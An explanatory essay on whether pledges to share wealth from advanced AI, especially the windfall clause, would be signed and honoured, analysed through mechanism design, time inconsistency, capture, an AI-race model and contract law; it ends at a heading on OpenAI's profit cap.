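# Would promises to share the wealth from advanced AI be kept? Incentives and the historical record

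## What makes a promise to share wealth hold

Plans to share the gains from advanced artificial intelligence (AI) would give the public some of the wealth that AI may create for the companies that build it and the people who own them. Nearly everyone can earn a wage, but few people own many shares or machines, so if AI systems take over most work, income will move from wages towards a small group of owners. Ownership is already much more concentrated than income in the United States. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) reports a Gini coefficient of 0.42 for income before redistribution and above 0.9 for ownership of publicly traded shares, on a scale where 0 means everyone has the same and 1 means one person has everything.

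Most proposals for sharing wealth from AI take one of five forms. Under a windfall clause, an AI company makes a binding pledge to give away a share of its profits if they become extremely large. A profit cap limits what investors may earn, and returns above the limit go to a nonprofit. A basic income is a regular, unconditional cash payment to everyone, which governments would fund here from taxes on AI. A public wealth fund, or sovereign wealth fund, is a pool of shares and other assets that a government holds for its citizens, which here would include stakes in AI companies. A compute dividend gives each person an allotment of AI use, or of compute, the computing power that trains and runs AI models.

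Nobody has yet earned profits on the scale these proposals would share, so each proposal is a promise. Whether the money arrives depends on the companies that earn it, the investors who own those companies and can move their capital elsewhere, the governments that tax and enforce, the managers who hold the money until it is paid out, and the recipients, who may have little to bargain with except their votes. All of them will act on the interests they have when payment is due, which may differ a good deal from their interests today.

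### Joining and complying

Mechanism design is the branch of economics that studies how self-interested people behave under different rules, and therefore which rules work. Its founder, Leonid Hurwicz, introduced its central idea, incentive compatibility, in 1972. A rule is incentive compatible when each party does best for itself by following it. *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' background paper to the economics prize Hurwicz shared that year, also describes a separate condition, the participation constraint, which requires that each party expect to be at least as well off joining an arrangement as staying out.

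A rule can pass one of these tests and fail the other. Suppose a company pledges to pay $30 billion in any year of high profits, and signing earns it goodwill worth $20 billion through easier hiring and friendlier regulators. Only the company knows its true profits. If nobody checks the accounts, a company that expects high profits will sign, collect the goodwill, report a poor year and pay nothing. The pledge satisfies the participation constraint but is not incentive compatible. Suppose instead that an auditor catches half of all false reports, and the fine is $100 billion. A lie then saves $30 billion and costs $50 billion on average, so the company does better to report honestly. But a company sure of high profits would then pay $30 billion for goodwill worth $20 billion, so it won't sign, though a company sure of poor profits still will.

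*Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory* (Myerson, 2007) gives a starker example. A manager runs a project that has a 50% chance of success with careful work. Abusing the position cuts the chance to 25% but gives the manager private benefits worth 30. If the manager has no wealth to forfeit and gets no reward for success, the punishment for failure must be at least as bad as losing 120 to induce careful work. No one would freely take the job on those terms, and Myerson likens the arrangement to drafting an unwilling manager.

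Governments can impose a tax without the consent of those who pay it, which is its main advantage over a pledge. But a tax works only on people and assets that cannot leave.

### Who signs a voluntary pledge

A pledge brings its benefits early and its costs late. Call the value of the goodwill b, the payment that may one day fall due T, and the company's chance of ever owing it q. A company that looks only to its own interest signs if

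b ≥ q × T

If signing a pledge brings a company goodwill worth $1 billion and could oblige it to pay $100 billion, signing is worthwhile only if the chance of owing the money is below 1%. A company that puts that chance at 0.1% expects to pay $100 million and signs, while one that puts it at 5% expects to pay $5 billion and refuses. The firms most willing to sign are therefore those least likely to pay. O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020) accept this in *The Windfall Clause*, the report that proposed the pledge of that name, writing that a firm's willingness to sign should fall as its chance of enormous profits in the near future rises.

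This selection depends only on what companies know about their own chances of winning. If ten rivals each put their chance at 0.5%, all ten sign, and the eventual winner is bound. So a pledge made early, before anyone knows who will win, is worth more than a late one. The benefit b may also include more than goodwill. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) models companies as gaining from a shared pledge because it makes their race to build powerful AI safer. Both points help explain why companies would sign, but neither bears on whether the winner will pay.

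### When the payment falls due

Economists call a promise time-inconsistent if it is worth making today but not worth keeping when it falls due. In *Rules Rather than Discretion*, Kydland and Prescott (1977) call a policy consistent if, at every date, it is the best choice given what has already happened and given that later choices will be made the same way. They showed that the best overall plan often fails this test, even when the policymaker is well informed and means well.

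One of their examples is a flood plain. A government would prefer that nobody built houses there, but if people did, it would want to protect the houses with dams and levees. It can announce that it will never build the dams, but builders can see that it would change its mind once there were houses to protect. So they build, and army engineers then put up the dams and levees. Another example is patents. Before an invention exists, a government does well to promise the inventor a monopoly. Once it exists, the public would gain if anyone could copy it, but inventors who expected the government to allow that would invent less.

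Promises about sharing AI wealth have the same weakness, whether a company or a government makes them. A company's pledge earns it goodwill while it needs staff, licences and public patience, but by the time the profits arrive, it has already had that benefit and has less reason to keep the pledge. A government that wants data centres will promise their owners moderate taxes, but it can raise those taxes once the data centres are built, because the owners cannot easily move them.

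The usual solution is commitment. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) defines commitment as actors binding themselves so that backing out is impossible or would leave them worse off, and the commitment is credible when others believe they will follow through. *Crisis without Collapse* (2026), which builds on the work of the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, applies the idea to redistribution. An elite that fears revolt will offer to share its wealth, but it loses its reason to keep the offer once the danger passes. The concessions that last are those the elite has turned into institutions, such as the vote, constitutional social rights and benefits that rise automatically in bad times. The paper's prototype is Otto von Bismarck, the German chancellor, who introduced social insurance in the 1880s while banning the party whose supporters he was trying to win over.

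### Promises that enforce themselves

Courts and constitutions may not exist, as between countries, or may be too weak to restrain the promiser. A promise then has to be self-enforcing, meaning that the promiser keeps it because breaking it would leave them worse off. Under the test in Telser (1980), *A Theory of Self-Enforcing Agreements*, a party stops keeping an agreement if and only if its current gain from stopping exceeds the expected present value of its gains from continuing.

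The test for a yearly payment can be written in one line. Suppose a company or government owes T every year. If it stops paying, it saves T this year and every year after. From next year, it also has a probability p of losing L a year, because customers leave, a government closes a market to it, or voters remove it from office. Money next year is worth less than money now, and the discount factor d is today's value of a dollar received next year. With d = 0.9, that dollar is worth 90 cents today, and a dollar received the year after is worth 81 cents.

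The total saving is T + dT + d²T and so on, which adds up to T/(1 − d). The expected loss starts a year later, so it is dpL + d²pL and so on, which adds up to dpL/(1 − d). The payer continues only if the loss is at least as large as the saving. The term 1 − d cancels, leaving

T ≤ d × p × L

With d = 0.9, p = 0.5 and L = $100 billion, the largest self-enforcing payment is $45 billion a year. The table gives the sums, in billions of dollars, for a payment below that limit, one at the limit, and one ten times the first.

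| Yearly payment T | Total saving from stopping | Total expected loss from stopping | The payer's best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 300 | 450 | Keep paying |
| 45 | 450 | 450 | Indifferent |
| 300 | 3,000 | 450 | Stop |

A promise to pay $30 billion a year holds comfortably when the penalty for breaking it is $100 billion a year. If the payment grows tenfold and the penalty stays the same, a payer no greedier than before stops paying at once. Better detection would not change this. Even if punishment were certain, the largest payment that would hold is $90 billion. A payer who cared as much about next year as about this one would still pay no more than $100 billion, since nobody gives up more than $100 billion a year to avoid losing $100 billion a year. At the original odds of punishment, a payment of $300 billion would hold only if the penalty were about $667 billion.

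The formula is severe in one respect, because it lets the defaulter save T for ever. If a payer could skip only a single payment, and the punishment then went on for good, the ceiling would be ten times as high, at $450 billion. I doubt

 many punishments would outlast the offence by that much, since customers forget and governments that want the money tend to settle.

A large promise holds if the penalty for breaking it grows with the amount owed. Suppose a company owes a tenth of its profits each year and would risk losing a quarter of them by defaulting. At the same odds, the most it would pay is 0.45 × 25%, or about 11% of profits, so it pays whether its profits are $10 billion or $10 trillion. Exclusion from a large market is such a penalty, because a company that sells ten times as much there has ten times as much to lose. The harm from bad publicity probably doesn't grow in this way.

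Myerson modeled a political case with the same structure. A ruler wants investors to bring capital into the country, and he keeps what it produces after paying them a return of 5% a year. He could also seize the capital and sell it abroad, but then nobody would invest again. Yearly output is the square root of capital plus natural resources, and the ruler discounts the future at 10% a year. With no natural resources, he can credibly invite up to 44.4 units of capital. That amount brings him 4.44 a year, an income worth 44.4 to him at that discount rate, which is the same as he would get by seizing the capital.

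If the country also has 12 units of natural resources, Myerson's formula makes the same capital worth 52.9 to a ruler who keeps his word and 79.0 to one who breaks it, because the resource income continues after the investors leave. Investors foresee this and stay away unless the ruler makes himself easier to overthrow. He can attract 52.4 units if he accepts about a one-half chance of losing power should he try to seize anything. With 25 units of resources, he is no longer willing to take that risk, and investment falls to zero. The richer a ruler is without investors, the less they can trust his promises, and the less willing he is to accept constraints that would make him keep them. An AI company or an AI-rich state would be in a similar position towards recipients whose work and spending it no longer needed.

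### What the payer can hide or move

The probability p depends on whether anyone can see the breach. If concealment cuts it from 0.5 to 0.1, the ceiling in the example falls from $45 billion to $9 billion. Hurwicz (2007), in *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?*, makes the related criticism that his fellow economists often treat an equilibrium, a state in which nobody gains by changing course alone, as if it enforced itself. That is true only if the players stick to legal moves. Real players can also make illegal ones, so a rule holds only if they still do best by following it when those moves are counted among their options.

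Much of what companies do to avoid paying is legal. Governments can tax profits, sales, electricity or compute, and some of these tax bases are easier to move abroad than others. Profit shifting means booking profits in a company or country where they are taxed less. If a government takes 20 cents of each dollar of profit, and moving that dollar to a tax haven costs 5 cents in lawyers and paperwork, the company saves money by moving it. Growiec and colleagues expect tax havens and creative transfer schemes to prevail unless governments cooperate, and they note that the owners of AI software can also manipulate the price they charge for it. They discuss basing each company's contribution on its sales inside the country as one remedy. They also suspect that giving people capital of their own would hold up better than taxing its present owners. This argument is about control, and it matters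 more as people's work loses value.

### Capture

Money can still go astray after it is paid. A fund or rule is captured when it ends up serving the people who run it, or the companies that lawmakers wrote it to bind. Those who guard against capture need guarding too, apparently without end. Hurwicz described an agency whose members took bribes and passed a percentage to their supervisors, who passed a percentage to theirs. The arrangement ended when higher judicial officials, several of whom wanted better posts, set up a sting. He drew the fairly hopeful conclusion from such cases that self-interest can keep guards honest if someone above them gains by exposing them, and that in a democracy voters can be the final guards.

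Voters are at a disadvantage in that role. Suppose a fund pays $500 a year to each of 100 million people, and ten companies share the $50 billion bill equally. A rule change that halved the payment would save each company $2.5 billion a year and cost each recipient $250. Each company could sensibly spend hundreds of millions of dollars lobbying for the change. A recipient would hardly give up a day's pay to stop it, and would keep the $250 anyway if others won the fight. The economist Mancur Olson built his theory of interest groups on this imbalance, arguing that small groups whose members each have a lot at stake organise more easily than large groups whose members each have little at stake.

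The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences reports a result from the economists George Mailath and Andrew Postlewaite, who studied groups in which people contribute voluntarily to shared projects and everyone must agree. The chance that such a group funds a project tends to zero as its membership grows, and in one of their examples this happens even though everybody knows that all could gain. The Academy connects this result to French villages, which required unanimity and were much slower than English ones to drain marshes and enclose open fields. Recipients of AI money would be a very large group, which argues for giving them a standing vote or a legal right to payment, so that they need not campaign each time.

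Capture can also be gradual. Growiec and colleagues point out that a fixed basic income soon becomes irrelevant in a growing economy, and that the owners of capital have a reason to lobby for one that grows more slowly than their own revenue. If the economy grew by 10% a year and the payment by 3%, after twenty years the payment's share of the economy would have fallen to about 27% of its original level, even though no government had cut it. O'Keefe and colleagues concede that a company rich enough to owe a windfall payment could also bribe or threaten lawmakers and judges.

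### Four questions for any arrangement

These tools come down to four questions, which apply equally to a company's pledge, a tax, a treaty and an oil fund.

- Who would join? The answer needs the benefit of signing, the expected cost, and some idea of whether the parties that sign are the ones that would ever have to pay.
- Who would pay when it falls due? Here the payment belongs beside the penalty at the size both might reach, and the most useful evidence comes from years in which the sums suddenly grew.
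- What can be hidden or moved? Profits, prices, capital and whole companies differ in how easily they slip away, and a rule is only as good as the base it rests on.
- Who can divert the money? That depends on who holds it, who can change the rules, and whether the people who would lose by a change would notice in time to stop it.

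## The windfall clause: would AI companies sign it and then pay?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed a windfall clause in *Superintelligence* (2014), which EA Forum's *Windfall Clause* cites as the origin of the idea. Bostrom argued that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, should serve all of humanity. He suggested that an AI company could honour that principle by paying its profits to shareholders as usual up to a very high ceiling, say a trillion dollars a year, and dividing anything above that equally among all people.

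A company under that rule would keep nothing it earned above the ceiling, so it would have no reason to earn more, and it would do better to spend any excess on lavish pay or a new headquarters than to hand it over. In January 2020, O'Keefe and colleagues replaced the ceiling with a payment that rises in steps and always leaves the company part of each extra dollar. They also measured profits against gross world product, so that growth in the world economy would not bring ordinary companies under the clause. Bostrom's trillion dollars was more than 1% of gross world product when he wrote, and it is less than 1% now.

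### What a signatory would owe

The schedule works like an income tax. A signatory owes nothing on profits up to 0.1% of gross world product, 1% on profits between 0.1% and 1%, 20% on those between 1% and 10%, and 50% on anything higher. Profits mean income before tax, and the money goes to a distributor, an outside body that would spend it or pass it on. In O'Keefe and colleagues' example, a firm earns 2% of gross world product. It owes nothing on the first 0.1%, 1% on the next 0.9% and 20% on the last 1%. The total is 0.209% of gross world product, or about a tenth of the firm's profits.

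The table applies the schedule to a world economy of $120 trillion a year, roughly its present size.

| Profit as a share of gross world product | Profit ($ billion) | Payment ($ billion) | Payment as a share of profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 120 | 0 | 0% |
| 0.5% | 600 | 4.8 | 0.8% |
| 1% | 1,200 | 10.8 | 0.9% |
| 2% | 2,400 | 251 | 10.5% |
| 5% | 6,000 | 971 | 16.2% |
| 10% | 12,000 | 2,171 | 18.1% |

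Nearly all the money would come from profits above 1% of gross world product. When a firm's profits double from 1% to 2% of gross world product, the amount it owes grows about 23-fold. At 1%, it owes a smaller share of its profits than many large companies already give to charity, but at 2% it owes a sum that shareholders would fight over.

O'Keefe and colleagues found only one firm with profits above 0.1% of gross world product, the state oil company Saudi Aramco. Apple, the most profitable technology company in 2018, earned about 0.06%. The chipmaker NVIDIA has since passed 0.1% because of AI spending. NVIDIA (2026) reported income before tax of $50.4 billion for the quarter to late January, and the company reported $141.4 billion for the following six months. In the quarter to 25 October, it had operating income of $77.5 billion and net income of $65.3 billion, which implies about $78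 billion before tax if its tax rate did not change. The four quarters total about $270 billion, or a little over 0.2% of gross world product.

If NVIDIA had signed the clause, it would owe 1% of the $150 billion above the threshold, or about $1.5 billion. The bill would be between $1.4 billion and $1.6 billion for any estimate of the world economy from $115 trillion to $130 trillion. NVIDIA returned $28.1 billion to its shareholders in the latest quarter alone, so it could easily pay this.

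How fast a firm's profits rise matters more than how much it would owe. O'Keefe and colleagues thought it unlikely that profits would jump quickly from the bottom step to the 20% step, and they counted on years of small payments to make compliance a habit. NVIDIA earned $84 billion before tax in the year to January 2025 and more than three times as much in the year to October 2026. If its profits kept growing at that pace, which few companies manage for long, they would reach 1% of gross world product in a little over two years.

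NVIDIA's accounts also show how much room there is to argue over what counts as profit. At least $29 billion of the $270 billion came from gains on shares that NVIDIA owns in other companies. Its lawyers could reasonably say that these gains are not the kind of windfall the clause was meant to cover, and the distributor's lawyers could reasonably disagree.

### The price of signing

O'Keefe and colleagues argue that the clause would cost a signatory little, because the payment is unlikely and far off. In their example, a firm in 2019 has a 1% chance of earning $5 trillion a year from 2060, and would then owe $488 billion a year forever. Discounted at 10% a year, that obligation is worth about $65 billion today if it is certain, and $649 million at a 1% chance. The $649 million is about 60% more than the drug company Gilead Sciences, the largest corporate cash donor of 2015, gave that year.

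The result depends heavily on the 41-year wait. A firm that earned 2% of today's gross world product a year, starting ten years from now, would owe $251 billion a year. By the same method, the pledge would cost the firm $8.7 billion today if it had a 1% chance of earning that much, and $87 billion if it had a 10% chance. For signing to be worthwhile, goodwill would have to bring in about $870 million a year in the first case and $8.7 billion in the second. O'Keefe and colleagues call the project time-sensitive, and the leading AI companies now tell investors that very large profits may come within years.

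Goodwill might be worth that much. The report cites a finding that firms with a strong reputation for social responsibility pay 38% lower wages than firms with a poor one. If a pledge had even a quarter of that effect on a large AI company's wage bill, the savings might cover the pledge's cost in the cheaper of the two cases. But those firms' reputations rest on many things besides one promise about remote profits. Engineers who own shares in their employer would also bear part of the pledge's cost.

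The larger benefit may be political. A company that became enormously rich without having promised anything would face demands to tax or nationalise it, so a pledge might cost it only money it would have lost anyway. A loose precedent is Union Minière du Haut-Katanga, a mining company in the Belgian Congo whose profits from uranium for the first atomic bombs were so large that they became a political liability. In 1946 it offered the colonial government a cheque worth between $22 million and $109 million in 2015 money for social welfare. The governor refused it because he did not want to draw attention to the size of the profits.

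Fear of nationalisation can evidently lead a company to offer money. But Union Minière chose the sum itself after the profits had come in, which a company can do without signing anything beforehand. A private contract also cannot stop a state from taxing the windfall, as O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge. They tentatively suggest letting a signatory apply to have its pledge replaced by a suitable tax. That would protect it from paying twice, but it would also give a rich signatory a reason to lobby for a low tax that counts as suitable.

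### A pledge as a way to slow a race

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, by Paolo Bova, Jonas Müller and Benjamin Harack, offers a stronger reason to sign. It starts from an older model of a race to build transformative AI, meaning AI that changes most of life irreversibly. Each firm has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum called mu, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, since being careful takes time, and the firm with the highest score wins.

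The winner's safety is also the chance that its AI causes no disaster. If there is a disaster, every firm gets 0. Otherwise, the winner gets 1 and each loser gets 1 − e, where e, called enmity, measures how bad it is to see a rival win. At e = 0.5, a rival's victory is half as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two firms have e = 0.5, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by 0.2. If the leader chooses safety s, the rival can overtake it only by cutting its own safety to just below s − 0.2, and its payoff from winning would then be about s − 0.2. Its payoff from losing is 0.5s. The rival stays behind as long as 0.5s is at least s − 0.2, which is true when s is at most 0.4. The leader therefore sets its safety at 0.4, and the race ends in disaster 60% of the time. In general, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by e, up to a maximum of 1.

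Now let both firms pledge a share t of the prize to good causes. Donation enmity, written here as w, measures how bad it is to see the prize go to those causes, on the same scale as e. With w = 0.3, a firm values a donated prize at 0.7, where winning and keeping everything is worth 1. The payoffs, if no disaster happens, become

winner: 1 − t × w

loser: (1 − t)(1 − e) + t(1 − w)

The donated part is worth the same to a firm whoever wins, so the firms have less to race for. The gap between winning and losing shrinks from e to e(1 − t), while the winner's prize falls only to 1 − tw. Dividing the gap by the prize gives the enmity that now governs the race:

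new enmity = e(1 − t) / (1 − t × w)

For a lead of 0.2, with e = 0.5 and w = 0.3, the formulas give these results.

| Share pledged | Leader's safety | Leader's payoff | Rival's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 10% | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.22 |
| 50% | 0.68 | 0.58 | 0.41 |
| 68% | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

If the leader pledges about two-thirds of the prize, it doubles its own payoff, because it gives up a fifth of the prize's value but no longer faces a 60% chance of losing everything. A 10% pledge, roughly what the 2020 schedule takes from a firm that earns 2% of gross world product, barely changes the race. A windfall clause meant to make racing safer would have to take several times more than the 2020 schedule, which is meant to spread wealth.

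The table assumes that the firms already know who is ahead. If they must sign before they know, each has to average over every possible lead. With two firms, mu = 2 and e = 0.5, the lead is larger than 0.5 in 56% of races, and the leader is then fully safe without any pledge. Counting the closer races too, average safety is 0.77. A firm wins half the time and loses half the time, so its average payoff is

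0.77 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.58

If both firms pledge everything, nobody gains from racing, safety is 1, and each firm gets 1 − w. Full pledging is therefore worthwhile as long as 1 − w is at least 0.58, which means w can be at most 0.42. This matches the value of about 0.4 that Bova, Müller and Harack report. The limit on w is higher in more dangerous races. With five firms and everything else the same, it is 0.67, so firms would sign even if they disliked the donations more than a rival's victory.

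Whether real companies fall below such limits depends on who values the prize. A founder who takes the risk of disaster seriously might value a donated prize at close to 1, since the world survives and the money does some good. An investor who counts only the company's returns would value it at 0, no better than the disaster, and would not agree to a pledge at any odds. To fall below the limit of 0.42, a firm must value a fully donated prize at more than 58% of one it keeps. Company directors answer more to such investors than to such founders, though some AI companies have given founders or nonprofit boards unusual control.

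### Everyone signs or nobody does

A safer race also benefits firms that haven't pledged, so each firm would like its rivals to sign while it stays out and keeps its whole prize if it wins. Bova, Müller and Harack address this with an assurance contract, a promise that takes effect only if enough others make it too, much as crowdfunding sites charge backers only when a project reaches its target. In their model, the winner owes the money only if every competitor has signed. A firm that refuses can't benefit from its rivals' pledges, because its refusal cancels them. Signing therefore makes sense whenever the firm would do better in a race where everyone has pledged than in one where no one has.

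The same condition gives each firm a veto. If five firms each have a 90% chance of signing, independently of one another, the chance that all five sign is 59%. With ten firms it is 35%. So at least one firm is most likely to refuse in a crowded race, which is also where the gains from a pledge are largest in the model. The firm most likely to refuse is probably one that believes it is far ahead, or one whose government regards the race as a matter of national security. Even a firm that wants the clause could threaten to refuse in order to get a smaller pledge.

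The condition would also fail if a new competitor appeared after everyone had signed. A firm about to owe hundreds of billions of dollars would welcome that, and might even help such a competitor get started. To prevent this, the contract would need a fixed list of firms and a date after which the pledges bind unconditionally. But those terms would remove the signatories' protection against a strong outsider, which was the reason for the condition.

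### When the leader knows it is ahead

Bova, Müller and Harack conclude that firms have no incentive to leave the clause during the race, even once they learn who is ahead. Their formulas support a narrower claim. With w = 0.3, a leader that has pledged the whole prize expects a payoff of 0.7. Without the clause, its expected payoff would equal its safety level, which is its lead divided by 0.5. The leader would therefore prefer no clause whenever its lead exceeds 0.35, which happens in 68% of races between two firms with mu = 2.

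Their conclusion holds up much better in crowded and hostile races. With five firms and e = 0.9, the leader would prefer to abandon the full pledge only about 15% of the time, because a small lead leaves it in real danger. They also concede that a leader will want to weaken a strong early pledge, and suggest that later work allow for renegotiation.

The model ends when somebody wins. It assumes that the winner then hands over the pledged share, but gives the winner no reason to do so. By then the danger has passed and the pledge has already had its effect on the race. With the whole prize pledged and w = 0.3, the winner has 0.7 if it pays and 1 if it keeps the money. This is a time inconsistency problem, and rivals can see it coming. If everyone thinks there is only an even chance that the winner will pay, a full pledge influences the race about as much as a half pledge, and safety falls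 from 1 to 0.68 in the example with a lead of 0.2. As the 2021 paper points out, firms would have good reason to look for a way to bind themselves, but that does not mean they have one.

### Who directs the money

Donation enmity also depends on who chooses the causes. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest giving firms some influence over the spending to make the clause more attractive to them. If the winner's chief executive controls the spending in practice, the winning firm would value donated money about as much as money it keeps, while its rivals may dislike the donations as much as the victory itself. If the rivals value the donations at 0.5, just as they value losing, the pledge changes nobody's payoff, and the leader in the earlier example stays at a safety of 0.4.

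The pledge could also make things worse. One person directing a vast foundation might trouble rivals more than a company paying dividends. If they value the donated prize at only 0.3, a full pledge raises effective enmity from 0.5 to 0.7, and the leader's safety drops to 0.29. The chief executive also has more to race for. Someone who owns 2% of a company that earns 2% of gross world product has a claim on $48 billion of its yearly profits before tax. Control over a foundation that receives $251 billion a year is a far larger prize, and it brings a reputation for generosity.

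The remedy is a distributor that every rival trusts about equally. O'Keefe and colleagues sketch three. The first is a fund whose expert managers come from several countries and cannot approve grants that mainly benefit their own countries. The second is a trust with every living person as an equal beneficiary. The third is a group of specialist teams that apply AI to development goals, under a board on which AI companies could hold seats. The trust is the hardest for a chief executive to steer, because its managers have the least to decide. But it would need a way to pay people in every country, including those whose governments would like to collect the money themselves.

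### Moving the profit

All the rates in the schedule are below 100%, so earning more never leaves a company poorer. Even if a firm on the top step also paid American corporate tax of 21% on the same dollar, with no deduction for the gift, it would keep 29 cents. But a company can still gain by moving profit out of the clause's reach if moving a dollar costs less than 1 cent on the second step, 20 cents on the third or 50 cents on the fourth. Few schemes are worth the trouble to save 1 cent. If moving a dollar costs 5 cents, a company that earns 2% of gross world product could spend $60 billion to move the $1.2 trillion that falls on the third step, and avoid $240 billion in payments under the clause.

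A company would find it hard to avoid the clause by booking profit in a subsidiary, the usual way of shifting it. O'Keefe and colleagues propose that the clause bind the parent company and count the profits of all its subsidiaries, wherever they earn them. Companies already combine the accounts of subsidiaries they control. Counting all the profits together makes the clause harder to dodge than national taxes, which have to divide one company's profits among many countries.

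The answer is weaker against a company that splits in two. Suppose the firm earning 2% of gross world product gives its shareholders separate shares in two independent companies, each earning 1%. Each new company owes $10.8 billion, for a total of $21.6 billion, where the original firm owed $251 billion. The shareholders own the same businesses as before and have saved $229 billion a year. A clause could require companies with a common origin to add their profits together. Founders who leave to start a new company would be much harder to catch, because the pledge binds the firm and not the people in it.

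A company can also shift profits from one year to another. It would owe $251 billion if it earned 2% of gross world product in one year and nothing in the next, but only $21.6 billion in total if it earned 1% in each year. An AI company that spends its income on training its next model shows little profit in any year, and it may do this just to keep up with competitors. O'Keefe and colleagues leave the treatment of reinvested profits to later work. They mention basing the clause on market value, which a company cannot push down without angering its shareholders. But a company might then owe money it hasn't earned, and would have to sell shares to pay.

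Early dividends, paid to shareholders before the distributor could collect, are less of a worry. American law requires companies to pay dividends out of surplus, which is what remains after they account for their debts. A legally binding pledge therefore seems to come first, provided it is already a debt when the dividend is paid. Companies now return money to shareholders throughout the year, so making payments under the clause due every quarter, as many taxes are, would close most of the remaining gap.

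O'Keefe and colleagues are too confident that a company selling its AI would not weaken the pledge. In their example, the AI is worth X trillion dollars, of which the company's shareholders would receive a third after the company honoured the pledge. If the company sells the AI to one that never signed, the sale price counts as profit, so the pledge applies to it too. They conclude that the owners gain nothing by selling for less than the full X and that the distributor loses nothing. That is correct if the pledge takes the same share of the sale price as of the later profits, but under the 2020 schedule it may take a much smaller share of the sale price.

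Suppose a company that has signed the clause owns an AI project with a 10% chance of earning $5 trillion in total and a 90% chance of being worthless, so a fair price is $500 billion. If the company sells now and books the whole price as profit, it owes 1% of the $380 billion above the clause's threshold, or $3.8 billion. If it keeps the project and the project succeeds, with yearly profits around 2% of gross world product, it will owe about a tenth of the $5 trillion. Given the 10% chance of success, the expected payment is $50 billion. Selling early at a fair price therefore avoids most of the expected payment, and a buyer that hasn't signed the clause has no reason to demand a discount. American cities that help to pay for sports stadiums sometimes guard against this with contracts that give the public a share when the team's owner sells. An AI clause could require any buyer to sign before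 the sale went through.

### Investors who prefer a company that hasn't signed

A company that signs the clause must compete for capital with firms that let investors keep all the profits. Suppose half of an AI company's market value depends on outcomes in which the clause would take 15% of profits. Its shares are then worth 7.5% less than those of an identical firm with no pledge, and it must sell about 8% more of them to raise the same money. An ordinary business could bear that disadvantage, but it is harder to bear in a race where companies raise tens of billions of dollars at a time. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that it could make a more public-spirited company less likely to win.

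One proposed solution is to pay the distributor in shares. The company could then issue new preferred shares, whose holders would receive their part of the windfall before the distributor received anything, so the pledge would not deter new investors. But if the company can always put new investors ahead of the distributor, it can shrink the pledge as much as it likes. If the distributor holds 10% of the ordinary shares and the company promises 60% of its profits to preferred shareholders, the distributor's part falls to 4%. The company could even sell the preferred shares to its existing owners. Some limit on new preferred shares would prevent this, but the tighter the limit, the more the pledge would deter new investors.

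Paying in shares also gives distributors an ownership stake, which O'Keefe and colleagues list among the defences against a signatory too powerful to sue. If the distributor holds the same class of shares as everybody else, the company cannot skip its dividend without skipping everyone's. Its own investors, whom it still needs, would object. Ranking the distributor's shares below the investors' shares would address investors' reluctance, but it would remove the better defence against a powerful company.

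### What a court could do

A windfall clause needs a court that would find the promise binding and order the company to pay, and a company that would obey. O'Keefe and colleagues make a good case that the promise would be binding. If the distributor promises something in return, such as publicising the company's gifts, the clause is an ordinary contract. If the distributor promises nothing, American courts can still enforce a promise that others have relied on. The *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, an influential summary of American contract law, treats promises to charities as binding even without proof that anyone relied on them. California and New York do require such proof, though setting up a distributor would probably supply it.

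The amount a court would award is less certain. The same passage of the *Restatement* says that the remedy for breach "may be limited as justice requires". A judge could find the promise binding and still award the distributor only what it had spent preparing for the money, perhaps some millions of dollars of the promised $251 billion. A clause with real obligations on both sides would be safer than a bare pledge, and one that stated the sum owed on breach would be safer still.

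The company's own shareholders might also sue to stop the payment, arguing that its directors gave away their money. Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, generally lets directors make reasonable gifts. In one case, a court upheld a settlement over a company's gift to a museum, although the parties disagreed on whether the gift was 7% of the company's net income or more than 15%. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that a court should judge the clause by its expected cost on the day of signing, as it would judge stock options. Facebook granted its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, options in 2005, when investors had recently valued the company at $100 million. The options later brought him more than $5.3 billion before tax, but that gain does not make the original grant unreasonable.

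Signing early would also help the distributor, because shareholders' time to challenge the contract would normally have run out before a windfall arrived. In Delaware, they generally have three years from the signing to challenge a contract of this kind. Carrying out the contract later does not restart that period, as a Seaboard shareholder learned after suing in 1990 over ship charters agreed in 1986.

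But the argument from expected cost works only if a company signs while a windfall is remote. If a company signs when it has a 10% chance of owing $251 billion a year within a decade, its directors would be making a gift with an expected cost of $87 billion, and would need to show that they expected something of comparable value in return. The race model could support their case, since a lower risk of disaster is also worth a lot to shareholders, but no court has yet had to weigh such an argument.

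The hardest case is a company that refuses to obey a judgment. O'Keefe and colleagues propose choosing courts with wide reach, making the company pay the distributor's legal fees, and giving the distributor access to any AI that would help the company in litigation. The last idea is clever, but the company would probably break that term first. Having the company pay the fees matters while courts still have power, because a distributor with no income could hardly fund a long case. The small payments on the 1% step would also help. At NVIDIA's present profits, they would give a distributor $1.5 billion a year for staff and lawyers before the large sums were at stake.

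Where courts can't enforce the pledge, it will hold only if companies find it in their interest to pay. In the earlier example, a company that risked a quarter of its profits by defaulting would pay at most about 11% of its profits. Payments under the 2020 schedule pass that limit when profits reach about 2.2% of gross world product. Companies have kept smaller promises. When Google went public in 2004, it announced that it would give about 1% of its equity and profits to its foundation, and it followed through the next year. That promise was about the size of the schedule's second step, it came due almost immediately, and Google's founders were still in charge.

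A company may be able to avoid paying without breaking the promise, because the parties to a contract can usually agree to change it, and the people who would have received the money are not parties. If the company has set up the distributor and chosen its board, it is close to negotiating with itself. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest naming an outside body with the right to sue the distributor's managers for neglecting its purpose, since normally only state attorneys general can do so, and they have little incentive to. That body would also need the right to block amendments. OpenAI's profit cap, promised in 2019 and replaced in 2025, is the closest any leading AI company has come to testing who can stop such a change.

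## OpenAI's profit cap, promised in 2019 and replaced in 2025

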